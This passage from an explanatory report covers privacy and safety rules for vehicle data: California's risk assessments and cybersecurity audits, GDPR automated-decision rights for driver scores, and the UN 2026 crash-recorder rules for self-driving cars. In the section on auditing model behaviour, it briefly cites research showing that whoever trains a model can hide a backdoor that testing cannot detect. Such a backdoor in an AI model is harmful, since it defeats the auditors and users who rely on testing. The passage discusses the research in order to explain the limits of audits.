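California introduced a similar duty on 1 January 2026, along with rules on cybersecurity audits and automated decisions. The state's Office of Administrative Law approved the package in September 2025, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations require a business to assess the risks before it starts any of several listed activities. Some of these activities concern training directly, while others are listed because of the kind of data involved or what the business does with it.

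| Use of vehicle data | Assessment needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training a pedestrian detector on clips with GPS positions | Yes | Precise location is sensitive information |
| Training it on clips marked only "town street" | Perhaps | Labels such as "child" may make the data sensitive |
| Training a drowsiness detector on customers' faces | Very probably | The system profiles people by physical characteristics |
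| Training a system to recognise drivers | Yes | It identifies people or verifies their identity |
| Selling braking data to an insurer | Yes | Any sale of personal information needs an assessment |
| Training a score that decides delivery drivers' pay | Yes | The score makes a significant decision about a person |
| Inferring a driver's health from visits to clinics | Yes | The inference comes from presence in a sensitive location |

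Information about people a business knows to be under 16 is sensitive, and an annotator who labels a recognisable pedestrian "child" may give the carmaker that knowledge. Altering faces before labelling makes that less likely.

A business also needs an assessment if it lets others train an identification system on its data, so a carmaker that lets its camera supplier train face recognition on cabin footage can't leave the assessment entirely to the supplier.

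The assessment report must give a specific purpose, and "to improve our services" is too generic under the regulations. It must also list the minimum information needed, its sources, the retention periods, the approximate number of people, the recipients and the safeguards, which may include federated learning and differential privacy. Employees who take part in the processing must contribute, which would include the engineer who writes the upload triggers. Someone with a say in whether the processing goes ahead must approve the assessment.

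California's risk assessment aims to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits. The business has to identify both, but the regulations don't require the report to include either. CalPrivacy could demand a complete report and still not learn how the carmaker weighed a better detector against the intrusion on pedestrians. A DPIA under GDPR has to include the risks, and the employment law firm Littler notes that it covers much of the same information as the California assessment. California accepts an assessment prepared for another law if the business adds whatever is missing, so the carmaker can write one document that meets both standards.

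Businesses file a summary with CalPrivacy that gives the number of assessments and the kinds of processing and data involved, and an executive attests to it under penalty of perjury. They don't routinely send the reports themselves.

### Cybersecurity audits and deadlines

California's annual cybersecurity audit applies to businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. It also applies to businesses above the CCPA's revenue threshold that process the information of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive information of at least 50,000 consumers, in a year.

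The invented carmaker may not know whether it reaches these numbers. If 10,000 of its cars are in California, their owners alone are far too few. But pedestrians are consumers too, and those cars upload about a million clips a year. If a quarter of those clips each showed a different recognisable resident, the carmaker would process the information of 260,000 pedestrians. It can't count them accurately without identifying them, so it would be safer to assume that the duty applies.

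The auditor may be an employee but must be independent of the cybersecurity programme. Findings can't rest mainly on managers' assertions. The auditor has to examine documents, take samples, run tests or interview staff, and the business must provide all relevant information the auditor requests. The regulations list 18 components to assess where they apply, including encryption, access limits, maps of where personal information is stored, audit logs, deletion and the supervision of service providers. None covers the accuracy of labels or what a model has learned. The business sends CalPrivacy a certificate of completion, not the audit report.

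| Duty in California | First deadline | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Automated-decision rules | 1 January 2027 | Whenever the business uses the system |
| Risk assessment for new processing | Before it starts | Review every three years; update within 45 days of a material change |
| Risk assessment for processing that began before 2026 and continues | 31 December 2027 | The same |
| Summary of risk assessments from 2026 and 2027 | 1 April 2028 | By 1 April after any year with an assessment |
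| Cybersecurity audit report, revenue above $100 million | 1 April 2028 | Every year the duty applies |
| Cybersecurity audit report, revenue of $50–100 million | 1 April 2029 | The same |
| Cybersecurity audit report, revenue below $50 million | 1 April 2030 | The same |

For the largest companies, the first audit covers 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2028. A carmaker that starts logging access in autumn 2027 will have little evidence to give the auditor for most of that period.

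### What CalPrivacy has checked so far

In July 2026, CalPrivacy began its first formal privacy audit, which covers gig platforms for transport, delivery and other tasks (*California Privacy Protection Agency Launches First Sectoral Audit, Targets Gig Economy Platforms*, 2026). These companies may collect workers' precise locations and performance data, and their algorithms influence who gets work, what it pays and whose accounts are suspended.

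The audit concentrates on access requests. Auditors will examine whether the platforms answer within 45 days, whether the answers are complete, and whether workers can use their rights in practice. Sabrina Ross, the agency's chief privacy auditor, explains why: "You cannot contest a decision made by an algorithm without the underlying data." That makes access a sensible place to start, but a platform that made a bad decision could still pass by handing over every record behind it. A similar audit of the carmaker would check whether an owner who asks for her data receives all 104 clips from that year.

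The California Privacy Protection Agency's November 2026 order against Hertz requires quarterly tests. Hertz must check that customers can submit privacy requests, keep an inventory of the trackers on its websites and apps, and review new trackers before adding them. It must also test opt-outs on different browsers and phones, on both the live service and the pre-release version. The testing requirements don't cover trained models or data from Hertz's cars.

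An auditor can easily test an opt-out by checking whether the tracker stops sending data. Honda paid $632,500 in a 2025 settlement with CalPrivacy over its handling of privacy requests, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *In its First Settlement, CPPA Settles with Honda Over Alleged Privacy Violations* (2025).

The agency can look further back and in more detail when it investigates. Its investigation of the retailer Tractor Supply began with a single consumer complaint. After the company objected to the investigation's scope, CalPrivacy asked a court to enforce a subpoena for privacy records from 2020 to 2025, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq.

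### Checking documents, data and behaviour

An auditor can read the company's documents, examine its data or test the model. A pipeline that passes one of these checks can fail another.

| Check | Insurer's driver score | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Reasons for using each input | DPIA, labelling contract, lineage record |
| Data | Whether recorded hard stops match a sample of trips | Whether sampled clips have altered faces and are within their retention period |
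| Behaviour | Whether the score changes when only the time of day changes | Whether it misses wheelchair users more often than others |

Documents are the easiest to check, and three of Volkswagen's four breaches concerned them. But they mainly record what a company planned to do. General Motors, for example, had a written data minimisation policy for most of the time it sold driving data.

An auditor can check the data to see whether a company follows its plan. Suppose the carmaker holds 2.6 million unlabelled clips and promises to delete each after 90 days. If 1% are overdue, an auditor who draws 300 clips at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If only 260 clips are overdue, the chance is about 3%. A small sample will therefore probably reveal a widespread deletion failure but miss a few forgotten files. The auditor has to draw the sample herself from the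 full archive, and even then she won't find a copy that nobody listed. She can check most retention dates without watching any video, which helps protect the privacy of the people filmed.

The carmaker could also show her a clean dataset it didn't train on. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud developed ways to check this using the data, the training code and copies of the model saved during training. A model briefly fits examples unusually well just after training on them, and one of their methods tests for this effect. If a saved copy doesn't show it for the clips the carmaker claims to have used just before saving that copy, the auditor has reason to doubt the record.

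The auditor tests the model's behaviour by running it on inputs she has chosen. Suppose the model is a pedestrian detector that misses 40 of 500 wheelchair users in staged scenes (8%) and 25 of 500 other pedestrians (5%). With samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about zero to six percentage points, so she can't be sure the gap is real. With 2,000 scenes for each group and the same miss rates, the interval narrows to between 1.5 and 4.5 points. She would then have good evidence of a fault that she couldn't have found by reading contracts or retention schedules.

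Behaviour tests can't establish whether the carmaker collected its clips lawfully, and they can miss deliberate sabotage. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing through inputs and outputs will find. A carmaker that buys a detector from a supplier it doesn't trust therefore can't rule out a backdoor by testing the detector on more scenes.

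Privacy tests such as membership inference need more access than ordinary performance tests. The auditor needs clips that were in the training set and comparable clips that weren't, and can run stronger attacks with the model's parameters. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues more broadly for such access, and says auditors also need information about how developers built and trained a system. European data protection authorities can demand all of this, but a car owner can't.

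### Explaining a driver score

An insured driver can do a more limited check of her own. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract with her, if a law authorises them or if she explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or her consent, she can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

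Whether this rule covers a driver score depends on the score's effect. A refusal to insure someone or a doubled premium probably qualifies, but a 3% discount probably doesn't. The insurer can't always avoid the rule by buying the score from a telematics company. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, and the same reasoning could apply to a driver score.

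In February 2025, the CJEU addressed how much a company has to explain, a question that SCHUFA had left open, according to another article on Mondaq. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached it.

According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

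Suppose an insurer starts at 100 points, subtracts 4 for each hard stop per 100 km and 0.5 for each percentage point of driving at night, and insures only drivers who score at least 75. A driver with 5 hard stops per 100 km and 20% night driving scores 100 − 20 − 10 = 70. A useful explanation would give her those inputs and show that 3 hard stops instead of 5 would have raised her score to 78. She can then check the stops against her memory, or object that she works night shifts at a hospital. If the score comes from a neural network, the insurer can still change one input and run the model again, but the result may not hold for drivers whose data differ from hers.

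She can't tell from the explanation whether the score is biased against night workers as a group. To check this, an auditor needs the data and accident records of many drivers.

A company that regards part of the explanation as a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that generally deny access when a trade secret is at stake. California's rules let the business itself leave trade secrets out of its answer.

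California's automated-decision rules are also narrower, covering only "significant decisions" about financial or lending services, housing, education, work and healthcare. They don't cover car insurance scores, because insurance isn't on that list and the rules limit financial services to things like credit, bank accounts and payment plans.

The rules also cover the same score if a delivery company uses it to suspend drivers without human involvement. The company must tell drivers about the system before using it, let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, and explain the logic and outcome on request. Human involvement requires a manager who understands the score, considers other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently, so approving every suspension with a click doesn't count. A supplier of the scoring system must give the delivery company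 the facts it needs for its own risk assessment.

### Why the pedestrian detector is different

Article 22 seems a poor fit for the detector, although a literal reading might cover it. The detector also acts without a human, and a failure to brake affects a pedestrian far more than a lost discount affects a driver. But it estimates only whether a person is in the car's path, without evaluating her as an individual or deciding what she is entitled to. Article 22's safeguards also suit a refused loan or insurance policy much better than a decision the car must make in a fraction of a second, when nobody could ask for human review.

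The answer is clearer in California, where emergency braking isn't on the list of significant decisions. Training the detector may still require a DPIA or a California risk assessment, since those duties depend on the footage and the risks of using it. A pedestrian injured because the detector missed her would need the car's record of the crash, and safety rules determine what that record must contain.

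## What if safety rules require data that privacy law would limit?

New UN rules on automated driving require cars to save street images from just before and after a crash, including images of people who never agreed to be filmed. WP.29 adopted the rules in two texts on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval under the 1958 treaty. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a 1998 treaty that the United States has joined, and binds manufacturers only in countries that have written it into their own law.

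Both texts cover automated driving systems (ADS), which do all the driving while they are active. Neither text applies to the hypothetical carmaker's current cars, because a person drives them and the pedestrian detector only assists. Suppose the carmaker launches a car that drives itself in towns and uses the same detector.

### The rules of June 2026

Manufacturers have four main duties under the new rules:

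- Safety management system: an audited, organisation-wide process for managing safety over the whole life of the ADS.
- Safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads.
- In-service monitoring and reporting: the manufacturer tracks how the system performs after sale and reports to the authority.
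- Data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD): a recorder of what the ADS did around defined events.

The ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 the rules rely more on the first three duties than on strict tests with pass marks. Authorities therefore judge evidence that manufacturers have gathered, so manufacturers have a reason to gather a lot of it.

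Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. According to the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to the treaty's parties on 30 July, it will be adopted and enter into force after six months, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object before then. CLEPA, the suppliers' association, also expected late 2026 or early 2027 in *Shaping the standard*, though UN News expected the regulation to take effect in about a month.

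### What the DSSAD records

The DSSAD records time-stamped events, such as the ADS being switched on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, or starting an emergency stop. It also saves a time series of detailed readings when triggered, for example by a collision. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists vehicle dynamics and sensor information among these readings.

Images were a late addition to the compulsory data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that by 16 April 2026 the expert group on recorders had agreed to make them mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. In May, WP.29's working party GRVA took up the same interval and adopted a revised version of the changes to the GTR, according to GlobalAutoRegs' entry on those changes. For Regulation No. 185, GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026)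 mentions new data recording specifications in the final June text but doesn't give the figures. They very probably match those in the GTR.

A car can't predict seven seconds ahead that it will hit someone, so it needs the same kind of constantly overwritten buffer that triggered uploads use. At ten images a second, each camera would save 140 images per collision.

GlobalAutoRegs' draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says the data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, whether it is stored in the car or elsewhere. In a car with manual controls, the driver must also be able to see on the display when the ADS was switched on and off, but data protection law may restrict access to the exact times. If the ADS starts at 7:40 every weekday, for example, those times can reveal when somebody leaves for work. WP.29 is due to adopt the guidance in March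 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The older UN Regulation No. 157, for automated lane keeping, recommends storage room for 2,500 time stamps, which it equates with six months of use. It leaves access to the data to national and regional law. Industry comments on the new rules also assume storage for several months.

### The older recorder and driver-attention data

The EU already requires new cars to have an event data recorder, which saves readings such as speed and braking around a crash. Its General Safety Regulation requires the data to be anonymised and the recorder to be incapable of storing the last four digits of the VIN. The corresponding UN Regulation No. 160 excludes the VIN, location, user information, date and time from its scope, as a recent supplement in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) restates.

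| | Event data recorder | DSSAD |
|---|---|---|
| Main trigger for detailed data | A severe crash | A wider range of events, including less severe collisions |
| Time of the event | Left out | Recorded |
| Street images | None | 14 seconds around the trigger |
| Main use | Studying crashes | Finding out who was driving and how the ADS behaved |

The older recorder protects privacy much better, but it may not record a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, their advice for the British transport ministry, point out that the recorder typically records only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags.

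EU law is strictest about driver-attention data. Under the General Safety Regulation, systems that warn of drowsiness or distraction may not continuously record, or retain more data than they need for that purpose within a closed loop. They must delete the data immediately after processing it, and third parties may never have access. A carmaker therefore can't use the mandatory warning systems in customers' cars to collect footage for training a better drowsiness detector. The driver's consent doesn't change this, because the rule governs how the system must be designed.

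The DSSAD seems to require data that privacy law would limit, since Chen and Hynd include the operator's status in what it records. An investigator may need to know whether the driver was ready to take over. The car can satisfy both rules by storing the conclusion, such as "user available: no", and discarding the image of the driver's face. A proposed revision of Regulation No. 160, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would add data about drowsiness and distraction warnings to the older recorder. That need not conflict with EU law either, if the recorder stores only whether a warning was active.

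### How much does an investigator need?

Authorities want enough data to reconstruct what happened. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report for the British government, Chapman (2022) argues that regulators without adequate data may have to take excessive precautions, which would hurt manufacturers too. But he warns against capturing excessive, sensitive or low-value data.

Some of the disputes are about how often a recorder should take readings. Regulators wanted the older recorder to take ten readings a second instead of two, and the expert group agreed despite industry objections about the burden, according to its notes on GlobalAutoRegs. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres between readings at the lower rate and 1.4 metres at the higher one. That difference can affect whether investigators can tell if the car braked before or after a pedestrian stepped out.

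The same group's papers describe a US crash in which warnings to the driver escalated in three stages. The first stage lasted five seconds and the second eight, so a recording that began seven seconds before the impact would have missed the first stage. The DSSAD's event list can fill this gap without more video, because it includes a time stamp for the start of a request to take over.

Camera images may matter more as driving systems change. Japan has raised concerns that it is hard to find the root cause of accidents involving end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions (GlobalAutoRegs lists its October 2026 paper). A conventional system can record that it classified a child as a bin, but an end-to-end model may never produce such a label, so investigators depend more on the images.

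CLEPA warns that requiring companies to retain excessive or non-essential data would raise cloud storage costs and complicate vehicle designs. It represents the companies that would bear those costs, and it doesn't specify in its statement which data is non-essential. In a joint paper, GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), CLEPA and the manufacturers' association OICA argue more specifically that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for trucks if the time series must be stored for several months.

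The amount of video collected depends on what triggers a recording. Suppose a carmaker has 100,000 self-driving cars and one in twenty has a collision each year. If each collision triggers a 14-second recording, the fleet would record about 19 hours of video a year for each camera a car carries. If hard braking also triggered a recording once a week in every car, the total would be about 20,000 hours.

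Near misses could reveal a fault before anyone is hurt, but they are hard to define, and regulators have left them to a second phase of work. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better one, the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary driving is so much more common than crashing that a trigger this accurate could still save data mostly from harmless journeys.

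No data protection authority appears to have published a view on the DSSAD's images, but several have dealt with dash cams. *Guidance for Drivers on the use of Dash Cams* (2022), from Ireland's DPC, says drivers should let footage record over itself unless they deliberately save it. In 2019, road.cc reported that the EDPB's draft guidelines on video put privacy ahead of filming in case of a collision. The final guidelines object to dash cams that constantly record traffic. By these standards, a short buffer is a fairly good design if it saves footage only when there is a collision, but a bad one if its trigger fires every week.

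### When does a recording duty provide a legal ground?

Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR allows processing that is necessary to comply with a legal obligation. Under Article 6(3), the obligation must come from EU law or the law of a member state, and that law must determine the purpose of the processing. A duty under American law therefore doesn't qualify, and a UN regulation qualifies only if EU law incorporates it. According to the European Commission, EU approval law incorporates UN regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) also sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. A carmaker should therefore cite the EU provision that applies to its approval, not just "UN Regulation No. 185".

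The manufacturer also has to check what the provision obliges it to do. A duty to build a car that can record a crash doesn't necessarily oblige the manufacturer to hold a copy of the data. Under German road traffic law, for example, cars with automated functions must store the position and time whenever control passes between driver and system, but the car's keeper is responsible for having this data passed on after an accident. The manufacturer can't use the keeper's duty as its own legal ground. The duty to carry out in-service monitoring is a better candidate because it applies to the manufacturer itself.

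The law that imposes the duty must also be proportionate. In 2014, the CJEU annulled an EU directive that made telecoms companies retain data about practically everyone's communications. A requirement to record fourteen seconds around a collision is far easier to defend, but legislators couldn't override the GDPR simply by requiring cars to archive every journey.

### One crash recording, three uses

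The carmaker's new model is driving itself in Munich when it hits a woman on a crossing. The DSSAD saves the events, the readings and 14 seconds of images, which also show a man running to help her.

If EU or German law requires the carmaker to keep the recording for the authority, that obligation is the legal basis for keeping it. Neither the woman nor the man can have the recording erased while the duty lasts, and the right to object doesn't apply. They can still ask for access, and the carmaker must secure the recording and delete it on time. German law limits the storage of handover data to six months, or three years after an accident.

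Even for this use, a legal obligation under Article 6 isn't enough if the images after the impact show the woman's injuries. Such images are health data, and Article 9 prohibits processing them without a separate exception, such as the one for legal claims. Reading the recording from the car also falls under the ePrivacy Directive, so an automatic upload requires consent or a law that specifically overrides the directive. Unless such a law exists, the carmaker should leave the recording in the car for an investigator with the legal power to read it.

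The carmaker's engineers will want the recording too, because few clips would be more useful for training the detector. The monitoring duty arguably covers finding out why the detector missed her and checking that a corrected version would have braked. Adding the images to the general training set is a new purpose, so the carmaker needs another legal ground, probably legitimate interest, and has to show that the reuse is compatible with the original purpose. The woman's injuries and lack of choice weigh against the reuse. Chen and Hynd expect the recorded data to support improvements to driving systems, but a legislature that wants to permit training on it would have to write that purpose into the law.

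Engineers can learn from the crash less intrusively by taking the positions, speeds and lighting from the recording and rebuilding the scene with an actor or in simulation. They can then train the detector on hundreds of variations without adding the woman's image to the training set. A rebuilt scene may leave out whatever caused the detector to fail, such as a reflection on the road, so the engineers should first confirm that the old version also fails on the rebuilt scene.

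The third request comes from an insurer that wants to establish who is liable. Often it needs to know only whether the ADS was in control at the moment of impact, which the event list shows. German law requires the keeper to have the handover data passed on to anyone who needs it to pursue or defend a claim from the accident. The insurer should get the images only if the parties dispute what the car could have detected, and it may not use them to set premiums. It has good reason to insist on direct access through the standard interface, because the data might show that the carmaker is at fault.

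TRL's *Task 6*, which gives privacy advice on low-speed automated vehicles, recommends that an outside auditor review the DPIA at least once a year. The auditor could also check the access logs to see whether anyone had moved crash recordings from the investigators' folder to the training team's.

### Security logs

The monitoring duty in UN Regulation No. 155 can also provide a legal ground for processing data, because EU law makes the regulation mandatory and the duty falls on the manufacturer. This ground covers only logs that help the manufacturer detect or investigate attacks, not complete driving histories.

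The carmaker can rely on legal obligation to reuse the logs for training a model that recognises intrusions, if the logs are necessary for the training, because the model serves the same purpose as the duty. A driver score trained on the same logs would need its own legal basis. For security work that goes beyond the regulation, the carmaker can rely on legitimate interest, since the GDPR's recitals recognise network security as one.

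### Data kept to meet a legal duty in California

The CCPA doesn't restrict a business's ability to comply with federal, state or local law, and a business can keep data despite a deletion request if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation. GTR No. 26 doesn't create such an obligation by itself. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is taking comments until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

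California's recording rule is stricter in some respects than the UN's. The state's Vehicle Code requires autonomous vehicles to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in autonomous mode, and to preserve it for three years. During that time, the carmaker can refuse to delete the crash recording. After that, it needs another reason to keep it.

Unlike in Munich, the carmaker doesn't need a legal ground to train on the recording in-house, but the training must still be proportionate and compatible with what the carmaker told people. If someone with a right to deletion requests it and the carmaker keeps the recording only to comply with the Vehicle Code, it may no longer train on that recording. Under a separate federal law, data from the older event data recorder has belonged to the car's owner or lessee since 2015, so an insurer generally needs that person's consent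 or a court order to retrieve it.
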